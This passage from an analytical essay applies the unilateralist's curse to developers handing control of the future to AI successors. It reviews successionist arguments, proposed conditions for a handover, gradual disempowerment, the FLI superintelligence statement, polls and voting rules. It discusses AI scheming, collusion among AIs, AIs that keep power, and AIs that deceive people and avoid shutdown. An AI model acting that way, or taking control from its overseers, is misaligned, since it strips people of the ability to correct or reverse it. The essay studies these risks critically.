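Kulveit thinks the pressure grows as AGI (AI that can do whatever a human mind can) gets nearer, and is stronger for people socially closer to those building it. This matters for the curse because, if he is right, the bias is largest among the few people able to hand over control, and grows as the decision approaches. He supports the account with a mechanism and a collection of quotations, but no measurements. A survey could test it by comparing how often people inside AI companies and similar people outside favour succession, and whether the gap is widening.

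One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that somebody could write much the same piece about AI safety. The commenter thought it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and saw the essay as an example of the AI safety movement developing a new weapon against its rivals. People who have spent years warning of catastrophe do also get to be heroes, and would also find it uncomfortable to learn that they had been wrong. Kulveit partly agreed, replying that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom and should have used several ideologies as examples. He added that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it.

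The objection is fair as a point about argument, because a motive for believing something doesn't make it false. But suppose that the diagnosis is equally true of both camps, so that successionists overrate successors by 1 and worried people underrate them by 1. The table shows that the two biases are not equally dangerous when any developer can act alone. The successionist's bias adds 17 percentage points to the risk of a mistaken handover, and the worrier's takes away 7. (Worriers would do more damage where every developer had to agree, because one of them could then block a good successor.)

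### Who becomes a developer

People who think a project is bad mostly don't join it. Suppose a large number of people study a successor with V = −1, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The less optimistic half do something else, and five people from the more optimistic half become the developers. The chance that at least one of them hands over is 85%, compared with 58% for five people chosen at random from the whole group.

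This kind of selection also weakens the remedies of majority voting and averaging. With five people chosen from the optimistic half, a majority wrongly favours the handover 19% of the time, up from 3.1%, and the average of their estimates is above zero about 22% of the time, up from 1.3%. The group excludes the people whose low estimates would have corrected the high ones. A vote among AI developers about succession would have this weakness even if they all voted honestly.

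Social pressure may have a similar effect on those who stay. According to Qureshi's summary, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, which gives cautious people a reason to keep quiet.

But the history of the AI companies doesn't fit this picture neatly. Metz and colleagues observe that the people who say they fear AI most are often the keenest to build it. DeepMind's founders believed understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Musk helped start OpenAI because he was afraid of what Google and DeepMind would do. In 2017 two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that they feared he would end up with "unilateral absolute control" over the resulting AI. He left the following year and later started xAI. Dario Amodei and about 15 colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. At Musk's trial, the judge called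 it ironic that Musk was creating a company in "the exact space" whose dangers his lawyers wanted to discuss.

Worry about AI draws some people into the business and keeps others out, so it would be wrong to assume that the leaders of these companies are mostly successionists. But each time someone distrusted the existing deciders enough to start a rival, they added another potential decider. In the model, that raises the chance of a mistaken handover even if the newcomers are as careful as the people they distrusted. The founders were trying to prevent one person from controlling AI, which is also a real danger, but their solution made the curse worse.

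### A developer who wants something else

The analysis so far assumes that the welcoming developer shares the others' aim but is mistaken about how to achieve it. Suppose instead that she wants intelligence to spread through the universe and doesn't mind whether humans survive. A successor might be worth −1 by the common standard and +1 by her own. If her errors are the same size as everyone else's, the chance that somebody hands over control is 92%, the same as if she shared the common aim and overrated the successor by 2. An observer who saw only her decisions couldn't tell the two cases apart.

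Better information can make a mistaken handover more likely when one developer wants succession even if it is bad for the common good. Suppose that better tests halve everyone's errors. With five unbiased developers who share an aim, the chance of a mistaken handover falls from 58% to 11%. If one of the five is a developer who welcomes succession, the chance rises from 92% to 98%, because she is now surer of getting what she wants. A biased developer would want to know about her bias, but this developer has no bias to correct and no reason to defer to the others' estimates. If her four colleagues decline, she learns that the successor is probably bad for the common good, but she may already have believed that.

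It isn't obvious, though, that real successionists are like this. Much of what divides them from their critics may be a question with a right answer. Faggella's case in New York depended on AIs being conscious. If they turned out to feel nothing, his own argument would count against handing the future to them. Many of his critics would presumably care, for their part, if the successors' lives were full and happy. To that extent both sides are estimating the same thing, and the curse applies. (Page was different here. Tegmark says that he called the question of machine consciousness a red herring.)

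Moral questions might have right answers too. If they do, a successionist who notices that almost everybody rejects her view has some evidence that her estimate of V is too high, just as an oil company has some evidence that it overvalued a field when every rival bids much less.

The charge of speciesism also gives developers a reason to ignore that evidence. If the developer whose estimate of +1 is the highest of five thinks the other four are unbiased, she should expect V to be about −0.09 and decline. If she thinks prejudice makes them underrate successors by 2, she would have expected their low estimates anyway and learns little from them. Her expected V is then about +0.4, so she hands over. Kulveit's theory gives his own side a matching reason to discount her opinion. Both explanations have some merit, since humans have an interest in not being replaced and builders have an interest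 in the worth of what they build. But if each side is convinced that only the other is biased, neither will lower its estimate, and deference won't work even though the question has an answer.

Others think there is no answer of that kind. The Vox article argues that value is always value to someone, not something seen from a cosmic vantage point. On that view, a successionist who hands control to AI has imposed her aims on people who didn't share them. The question becomes who is entitled to decide. Kulveit complains that successionist arguments tend to avoid this question, and also avoid asking whether replacement should go ahead if people don't agree to it. He thinks most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would have to come about mainly through force or trickery.

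A successionist can reply that if people may defend humanity simply because it is theirs, she may pursue her project simply because it is hers. But carrying out a handover needs more justification than refusing one, because it ends the debate for everyone, whereas a refusal leaves her free to keep arguing. People can accept this even if they disagree about what is valuable.

Each reading probably fits some developers. A rough way to tell which fits a particular developer is to ask what she could learn about a successor that would make her refuse it. If she has an answer, such as finding out that it isn't conscious, then evidence and other people's estimates should matter to her. If nothing would change her mind, the remedy must be what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, in which she keeps her own opinion but lets a group, rule or institution decide whether to act on it. She might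 accept that out of respect for other people's claims. If she doesn't, only laws, or colleagues who refuse to help, can stop her.

OpenAI's founders ran into the same difficulty while working out who should control their technology. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own it and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide. Two years later Musk wanted a board of about twelve people with "strong & sensible morals", or probably sixteen if it was really going to decide the fate of the world. Such a board is a sensible way to reduce error, because one mistaken member can't decide for everyone, but it hardly makes the decision more legitimate. Mother Jones points out that a dozen or so people chosen for meeting Musk's idea of good morals are not a democracy.

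## A 2026 proposal to hand over to morally reflective AIs

A developer who wanted to hand over only to a worthy successor would need a way to recognize one. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) lists six conditions that AIs should meet before people let them make most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. In a footnote, he uses Faggella's terms and favors a "worthy successor" over an "eternal hominid kingdom".

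He asks whether to hand over, not when, and he doesn't think current AIs are ready. His proposal is a good test of the curse because he tries hard to rule out bad successors.

### Why he wants a handover

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become much better than people at making decisions, for three reasons. The first is virtue. Humans evolved through a process with no moral aim, whereas developers can design AIs to be moral, so he sees less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could be. He suspects he would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to hold the job. The second is intelligence, which people will need for problems such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them on competition. The third is speed, because some threats may require faster decisions than any human can make.

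He wants the AIs to be "reflective", meaning that they reason carefully about ethics and change their values as a result. He would be alarmed by AIs that locked in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, because every earlier society made terrible moral mistakes and it would be suspicious if this one were the first to avoid them. He also does not think good advice from AIs would be enough. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects them to ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously.

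He then compares three futures. In the best one, the right values guide how the world uses its resources. In the second, a compromise among reasonable values guides it. In the third, no particular values guide it, and decisions are made much as they are now. He guesses that the second future is worth less than 10% of the first, and the third less than 10% of the second. He thinks a successful handover would probably lead to the first future if there are objective moral truths and to the second if there aren't. Without a handover, he expects the third.

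On these guesses, a future under human control is worth less than 1% of the best one. Suppose a developer accepts them, believes in moral truths, counts a botched handover as worth nothing and thinks she has only one chance. She should then hand over if success is more than 1% likely. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend this. He wants strong evidence first, and a botched handover could be much worse than nothing if it caused large-scale suffering. People can usually wait for the evidence, but a developer who expects a rival to hand over next month doesn't believe she can.

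Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set a much higher standard in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. By "unaligned" he meant an AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want. He called such an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must produce at least 90% of the value an aligned AI would.

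A successor that would achieve half the value of the best possible future is, by the guesses above, more than fifty times better than leaving humans in charge. But it fails Christiano's test if an aligned AI would get close to the best future. The two writers could agree on everything about this successor and still disagree about whether to accept it, because they expect different things of humans. Christiano thought that people with an aligned AI would keep refining their views and adopt better ones as they grew wiser. Such disagreements widen the spread of estimates of V, and the developer with the lowest opinion of humanity is the most likely to act.

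Christiano's best guess was that an unaligned AI would recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build an aligned one, but he said that more thought could move that figure to 0% or above 90%. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would let them think longer before doing anything irreversible. He regarded an unaligned successor as a plan B, and worried that the subject encouraged people to hope for the best without justification.

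*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply, suggests that such pessimism often comes from the stereotype of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Christiano had asked readers to picture something less exotic, an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its profits. He thought it was as accurate to compare AIs with corporations as with children.

### Six conditions

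Bentham's Bulldog would look for all of the following before handing over most critical decisions:

1. Alignment: strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. This could come from consistently good behaviour in important situations where they could misbehave, or from research that reveals their motives by examining their inner workings.
2. Philosophical aptitude: a real interest in finding moral truths, and a willingness to change their minds. They should sometimes hold moral views that people don't.
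3. No lock-in: an unwillingness to fix their present values in place without a strong reason to think those values correct.
4. Coherence: preferences that stay stable over time and change only for good reasons.
5. Intelligence: enough for the decisions in question. AIs slightly smarter than people could make some important decisions, but should make most of them only once they are vastly smarter.
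6. Testing: a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AIs.

These would exclude many bad successors. A developer who took them seriously would not hand over to a system just because it was clever and pleasant to talk to.

The first two conditions can conflict. One reader, commenting on the essay at Forethought's site, asked why an AI aligned with human values would be willing to endorse a different morality. If an AI recommended remaking the world's forests and oceans to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and most people were horrified, a hopeful developer would see philosophical aptitude, since the AI had reached a moral view that people don't hold, while a worried developer would see misalignment. Both developers can apply the conditions honestly and get opposite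 results. If either can act alone, the hopeful developer's judgment determines whether the handover happens.

Philosophical aptitude is also the vaguest condition, and Bentham's Bulldog is flexible about how much of it he requires. In the sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that people could ever, even in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He places current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. But he also thinks that AIs somewhat better than the best human philosophers would make better decisions than people would by default, even if they hadn't solved ethics. A developer in a hurry could decide that this lower standard was enough.

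The alignment condition has an exception too. He says people shouldn't hand over until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse". This may be ethically right, since a poor successor could be better than a catastrophe. But the developer who judges whether the alternative is worse will often be judging a rival, and may be especially unlikely to do so fairly.

### Who certifies the successor

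Bentham's Bulldog writes that "we" should look for these properties, but five competing developers do not act as one group. One of his readers asked what auditing bodies exist to check whether AIs' values are drifting. If no such body has authority over the developers, each developer decides for herself whether her own AI is fit to be a successor.

If five developers each use a test that wrongly passes a bad successor 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one test passes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, the chance is 65%. To reduce it to 10% with five developers, each test's error rate could be no higher than about 2%.

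For comparison, the risk was 58% when the five developers relied on their own estimates of a successor with V = −1. How much a test lowers that risk depends on whether it gives a developer information beyond her own estimate. At V = −1, her estimate is favourable 16% of the time. If the test's errors are independent of her estimate, both wrongly favour the successor only 1.6% of the time, and the group's risk falls to 8%. If the tests mislead only developers who already favoured the successor, the risk stays at 41%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether she marks the test herself or someone with no stake in the result does.

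A bad successor might fail only one of the six conditions. An AI could be obedient, coherent, brilliant and well tested but bad at ethics, and then only the test of philosophical aptitude could catch it. If that test wrongly passes such an AI 30% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five developers testing independently will pass it, however strict the other tests are.

The value of a certificate also depends on what share of candidates are good. Suppose that one in ten is good and that each developer's test is right 90% of the time about good and bad candidates alike. Then half the AIs that a lone developer certifies are bad. If five developers test every candidate independently, nearly every good candidate and 41% of the bad ones will be certified by at least one developer. When people learn only that somebody has certified a successor, the chance that it is good is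 about 21%.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to test aptitude. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reached the philosophers' own conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than people, and each generation of AIs would then grade the next. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to write. For example, many people can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, but very few could have done it themselves.

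He admits that this ability might run out at some level, and that a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might be equally skilled and never agree. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that having AIs grade their successors would work well enough. Mistakes could also build up. If each round had a 5% chance of introducing a flaw that later graders couldn't see, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such flaw after ten rounds.

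The conditions are still useful, because a developer who applied them would be less dangerous than one who didn't. But a condition limits the curse only to the extent that developers can't interpret it for themselves. "Has run a company profitably for five years" would leave less to the developer's judgment than "is genuinely interested in finding the moral truths", though it would also be weaker evidence about the AI's ethics.

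### An international project, regulation and agreement among AIs

The essay's safeguards mainly address selfish deciders. Bentham's Bulldog fears that companies or governments will build AIs to promote their own interests and then hand over to them. He suggests an international project in which the relevant parties jointly build the AIs that will shape the future. He also suggests regulation that requires developers to build virtuous AIs and tightly restricts who may create AIs at all, pointing out that private actors aren't free to build nuclear bombs.

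These safeguards would also help prevent honest mistakes, because they reduce the number of deciders. At V = −1, a single project that relied on one judgment would cut the risk from 58% to 16%, though one outsider with a comparable system would raise it to 29%.

His other safeguard is to hand over only if AIs from different developers agree. He imagines Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each building an AI that is supposed to be ethical and reflective. Before giving the leading models power, governments would require them to converge on a plan, while human and AI investigators made sure the models weren't colluding.

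If each of three AIs wrongly approves a bad plan 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three approve it 0.1% of the time. If their errors are identical, the figure is 10%, and the second and third AIs provide no extra protection. Even if the errors are identical for only one plan in ten and independent for the rest, all three wrongly approve about 1.1% of the time, about eleven times as often as with full independence.

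There are good reasons to expect the AIs to share errors. Some people doubt that an AI that can't feel pain could understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. If so, three AIs could agree on a moral error because they all learned it from people, and investigators looking for collusion would find none. The AIs might also share a motive. If all three wanted power, each would have its own reason to approve a plan that gave power to AIs.

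A plan that he credits to Carl Shulman would partly fix this. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would then identify the AIs that did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and ask those AIs about ethics. AIs that reason differently should make different mistakes, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence. But the chosen AIs could share a method that works on checkable questions and fails in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right way to reason about ethics may differ from the right way to reason about checkable questions.

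Requiring agreement can also block good plans. If each AI approves a good plan 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three approve it only 73% of the time.

One reader thought the safeguard would fail for a simpler reason: only a few companies build the leading models, and a conspiracy could manipulate them all. The author replied that AIs under the sway of giant companies presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could make its AI virtuous, wait for people to hand over to it, and then rewrite it, because the company would still "have the keys". The AI would really have met the condition at the handover, but that wouldn't protect anyone once the company rewrote it.

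Agreement among AIs also protects people only if every decider waits for it. A developer who believes her own system is the wise one has little reason to wait for her competitors' systems to agree.

### A handover in small steps

The handover discussed so far is a decision that a developer makes on a particular day, but it might not happen that way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose control through many small changes, even if no AI ever seized power or planned to.

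The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AIs do the work, most of the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions become slower than their rivals and eventually lose out to them. Each change also makes the others harder to resist. For example, citizens might use the state to protect their jobs, but rich AI companies can lobby the state.

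Much of this is competitive pressure rather than the unilateralist's curse. A company that replaces its managers with AIs may think the overall trend is terrible and still join it to avoid bankruptcy. Neither better estimates of V nor deference to other people's estimates would stop the company.

The curse could still start such a race. Suppose every company would prefer to keep people in charge as long as the others did. The most optimistic company gives its AIs control first, for reasons it sincerely thinks are good, and the rest have to follow. One company's overestimate then changes what all of them do, even though most of them judged correctly.

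The curse can also apply to each step of a handover separately. Suppose the handover with V = −1 is divided into ten steps, each of which makes the future worse by 0.1. Any of the five developers can take each step for everyone, and a developer's error about the whole handover is the sum of ten independent errors about the steps. Her typical error about one step is then about 0.32, three times the harm the step does. There is a 91% chance that at least one developer approves a given step. On average, the group takes nine of the ten steps and loses 0.91, compared with an expected loss of 0.58 if it makes a single decision about the whole handover.

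This happens because a developer who judges the whole handover can offset an overestimate of one step with an underestimate of another. If the group decides step by step, someone's overestimate decides each time. (If each developer makes the same proportional error about every step, splitting the decision changes nothing.)

Splitting a handover into steps could also make it safer. If no harm is done until the tenth step, the group has to make ten mistakes in a row, which happens 37% of the time, compared with 58% for the single decision. Whether splitting helps depends on whether people can stop halfway without losing much. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competitive pressure, they would lose a lot by stopping, and a step that the group refused one year would come up again the next.

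Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handover to include some explicit human decisions. AIs might do much of the world's work and take part in its social life, but he thinks they wouldn't be in charge until people gave them control of the legal system. He also suggests giving AIs political rights, after which they could outnumber human voters. In a democracy, a legislature would normally have to approve such steps, so a single enthusiast couldn't take them alone.

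He is probably right that such decisions will arise, but they may come too late to matter much. In Kokotajlo's example of the child king, the Vizier governs long before anyone changes the law. By the time a parliament votes on AIs' legal status, AIs could be drafting the statutes, advising the judges and running the economy that pays for the courts. Refusing would then be disruptive, and legislators would depend on AIs for advice about whether to refuse. The curse is more likely to affect earlier decisions, such as letting an AI design its successor or run a ministry, because they would look smaller and need fewer people's consent.

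### Handing power back

Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible through a legal process comparable to a constitutional convention. He rejects irreversibility as a special objection to AI rule because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He asks why it should be less risky for humans to hold power that AIs might later take over than for AIs to hold power that might return to humans.

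One answer is that humans can carry out the first transfer whenever they choose, but the second needs the cooperation of whoever has become more powerful. A good legal process would help only if the AIs obeyed it.

His proposal is also in tension with his argument against leaving humans in charge with AI advisers. He says that letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would make the play worse, and that letting humans veto the decisions of wiser AIs would likewise make those decisions worse. But a right to take back control is also a veto. If people's judgment is too poor for them to overrule the AIs on individual decisions, it is hard to see why they should be trusted to dismiss the AIs altogether. The best reply is probably that early AIs will be less reliable, so the veto is worth having at first and could lapse later. Someone would then have to decide when it should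 lapse, and that would be a second irreversible decision.

The AIs could also return power voluntarily. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post from August, suggests they might do this if they concluded that the handover was a mistake by human standards, either because it lacked broader consensus or because the people who made it had overestimated the outside danger. They would then be correcting a unilateral decision on behalf of the people it overruled. They might also return power because they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at a higher level of ability, or because they saw bad values spreading among AIs and wanted to act before adopting those values themselves.

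The handover in the post is also more limited. The AIs would stay at roughly human intelligence, deal with urgent dangers such as a rogue superintelligence, and put off questions like space settlement until they understood human values better. A mistake about such a caretaker would do less harm than a mistake about a permanent ruler, as long as the AIs remained caretakers.

Suppose that AIs return power after half of all mistaken handovers. With five developers and V = −1, the chance of a lasting mistake falls from 58% to 29% if the developers are as cautious as before. But a developer who expects half of her mistakes to be reversed has less reason for caution. If each developer has the same prior as before, doesn't adjust for the other four, and counts the harm of a bad handover at half its size, she would hand over on any estimate above −0.39 instead of 0. The chance of a mistaken handover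 would then rise to 79% and the chance of a lasting one would be 40%, so the reduced caution would remove more than a third of the benefit.

The successors that handed power back would also tend to be the better ones. An AI honest enough to admit that it shouldn't be in charge is a fairly good successor, while one that wanted power for itself would keep it. So handing power back would help most with the milder mistakes.

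People would also need to be able to take power back. The August post expects them to stay busy answering the AIs' questions and explaining their own values. A commenter replied that this wouldn't be enough, even with human institutions kept intact. Reviewing someone else's plans is different from making and carrying them out, and people learn to judge difficult work by doing it. AIs would take over the hardest decisions first, and those are the decisions that trained human judgment. The loss of judgment would be hard to see because people's reviews could still sound competent. If the AIs governed well, keeping human skills alive would look like a waste of money. After thirty years, a parliament could still have its building, procedures and legal right to resume control, but no members who had ever governed anything.

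## Putting succession to a vote

Bentham's Bulldog leaves open who should judge whether an AI is fit to take over. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched a short statement that would split a closely related decision between scientists and the public. More than 70,000 people have signed it. FLI's president is Max Tegmark, the physicist who witnessed Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk.

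### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until the public has also given its strong buy-in. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

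Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI and five Nobel laureates. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, explained why the public should have a say: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

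A successor that had really taken over would no longer be under anyone's control, so however wise and kind it was, it would fail the scientific condition, which includes the word "controllably". But the prohibition covers only development, and the signatories set no condition for handing over control afterwards. If scientists agreed that people could control a superintelligence, the public approved, and governments lifted the prohibition, a developer could build a controllable system and then choose to stop controlling it.

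There is still good reason to ask the public at the earlier stage, because people may hand over control gradually, with no clear moment for a vote. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes executives and generals who defer to AI advice because it keeps being good and their rivals use it too, until their job is to click "yes, go ahead".

The Statement sets no threshold for consensus or buy-in and names nobody to judge when either exists. If each developer decides for herself whether scientists broadly agree, the most optimistic developer again decides for everyone.

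Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, collected the early debate in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball couldn't see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe", and said he would have stayed silent if the text had said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, who had thought the conditions were a compromise meant to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a low enough risk. The Statement requires a consensus, which is a weaker condition than proof, but scientists might still need to study something close to a superintelligence to reach that consensus.

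One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few have, but people were able to regulate cars after seeing their effects, and they might not be able to regulate anything after a handover.

### What Americans have told pollsters

With the Statement, FLI published a poll by Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" and a sentence saying that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. 64% then said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should wait until they had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were content with development under current conditions, and 16% were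 ambiguous.

About 64% oppose building superhuman AI now, but only 30% said it should never be built. The other 34% or so would accept it after evidence of safety, and together with the 16% who already accept it, they make up about half the country.

Tegmark told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible" in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The 95% therefore includes people who weren't sure, and the roughly one in ten who were happy for companies to proceed in the normal way.

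In Bryson Gillette's survey, 65% of respondents thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought the same of possible human extinction. But 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it, which means many respondents must have accepted reasons on both sides.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked about replacement again in February 2026, in a survey of 1,004 likely voters. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026) reports that respondents overwhelmingly preferred a "pro-human" future to an AI race focused on human replacement. They chose between pairs of opposing statements, a format that tends to produce lopsided results, especially if one side is labeled "pro-human".

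Polls not backed by a campaign show similar but less dramatic results. The Associated Press-NORC Center found that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, and about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and found that people want to slow AI down, but very few want to stop it completely. Most thought the US must develop it faster than China.

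That same month, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The proposal combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the 68% figure doesn't measure support for the ban alone. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported a similar view in September 2023, when 63% of voters in a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

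These polls were conducted in one country and were about how to develop AI, not whether to accept a good successor. Someone can want human control today, as Bentham's Bulldog does, without ruling out a handover later.

### Four ways for developers to defer

A developer who accepted the Statement's conditions would be practising moral deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They discuss several rules a group could follow, and the results for the five developers in the earlier model would differ greatly between them.

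Under the oddest rule, the tallest person able to act decides alone and everyone else holds back. This removes the curse completely, because height has nothing to do with optimism, but it also makes the group as fallible as one developer. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt the rule. But a government that gave one company a monopoly on advanced AI would be applying something similar, as long as it didn't choose the company because its leaders were enthusiastic.

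Developers could instead defer to existing laws and customs wherever the curse would lift if everyone obeyed them. One advantage is that people already accept many of these institutions. Informal ones can work too. After some people worried that two studies could help others make bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, although no law required it.

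National laws on succession apply only within each country's borders, so one country's rejection of a successor doesn't bind the others. Suppose five countries each refer the decision to a panel of five independent experts who are as accurate as the developers. Each panel wrongly approves the bad successor only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five countries approves it is 15%. Where a country has no law on handovers, a developer who obeys the law may be deferring only to her own board.

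Under a third rule, the developers hold a majority vote, accept the verdict and urge others to accept it. At V = −1 this cuts the chance of a mistaken handover from 58% to 3%, and at V = +1 the group still approves 97% of the time. A majority follows the middle estimate, so one wild optimist can't move it far. (Shared errors weaken voting, as they weaken averaging.)

If the developers can't meet, each can imagine the vote and act only if she thinks most of the others would approve. This works as well as a real vote if she predicts their views perfectly, but people tend to assume that others see things as they do. If each developer's guess at the middle estimate lies halfway between the truth and her own opinion, the chance of a mistake at V = −1 rises from 3% to 20%. If each assumes that the others agree with her, the imagined vote always matches what she already wanted to do, and the chance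 goes back to 58%.

| Rule for five developers | Mistaken handover at V = −1 | Good handover at V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | over 99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Imagined vote, perfect predictions | 3% | 97% |
| Imagined vote, predictions halfway to one's own view | 20% | over 99% |
| Imagined vote, everyone assumes agreement | 58% | over 99% |

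Cautious developers make the same mistake in the other direction, but the errors don't cancel out, because succession takes only one developer who wrongly imagines a yes. Bostrom and colleagues think the imagined vote should still help somewhat, provided that the optimists know they are optimists. A successionist who mostly talks to other successionists may not know this about herself. She could look at the polls. They don't measure her rivals' views, but if she is surprised that eight in ten people want human control, she should trust her other guesses about people's opinions less.

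### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues begin with a vote among the people able to act, partly because that group is easy to identify. They then raise several reasons to change who votes, but do not decide between them.

A vote among AI developers leaves out people who could have acquired the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. In the earlier example of five developers from the more optimistic half, a majority wrongly favoured the handover 19% of the time. Adding four people from the other half cuts this to 0.3%, because none of the four would approve and a majority of the nine would therefore need all five developers. At V = +1, where the successor is good, the five developers still outvote the other four and the handover is approved.

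Some of the obvious candidates have recently left AI companies. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with him. Former employees also know how the systems work. People who refused to join on principle are harder to identify, because anyone who never joined can claim that was the reason.

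Fairness can also be a reason to exclude someone from the vote. In an example from the 2016 article, four nations agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering, and a fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth nation to influence the others without making the same sacrifice. Among the five developers, however, excluding someone who would ignore the result doesn't make a mistaken handover less likely. If she favours the handover, she carries it out anyway. If she doesn't, three of the other four must approve it, whether or not she votes. The chance of a mistake at V = −1 is therefore 17% with or without her vote. Excluding her helps only if she wants a vote enough to promise to accept the result.

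The fairness argument doesn't apply to the public in the same way, because most people have no power to hand the future to AI and so have none to give up in exchange for a vote. This makes someone who would keep protesting after a yes vote different from the fifth nation.

The argument for including the public is that a handover would affect everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents who could act approve, but almost all of the millions of people affected are opposed. They suggest it might be morally better to ask the millions. The millions would not necessarily be more accurate, because a large vote magnifies even a slight tendency to judge correctly or incorrectly. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on a successor. If each has a 51% chance of judging it correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority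 is right only about 2% of the time.

One remedy would be to admit only people who know enough to judge, but the result might depend on how one measured knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. The pollsters counted it as correct to say that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who knew the alarming facts scored higher, and part of the difference may come from that. If experts are instead the people who work in AI, 52% of them supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group the firm lists. (They gave even more support to heavily regulated development, so some of them must have approved of both.)

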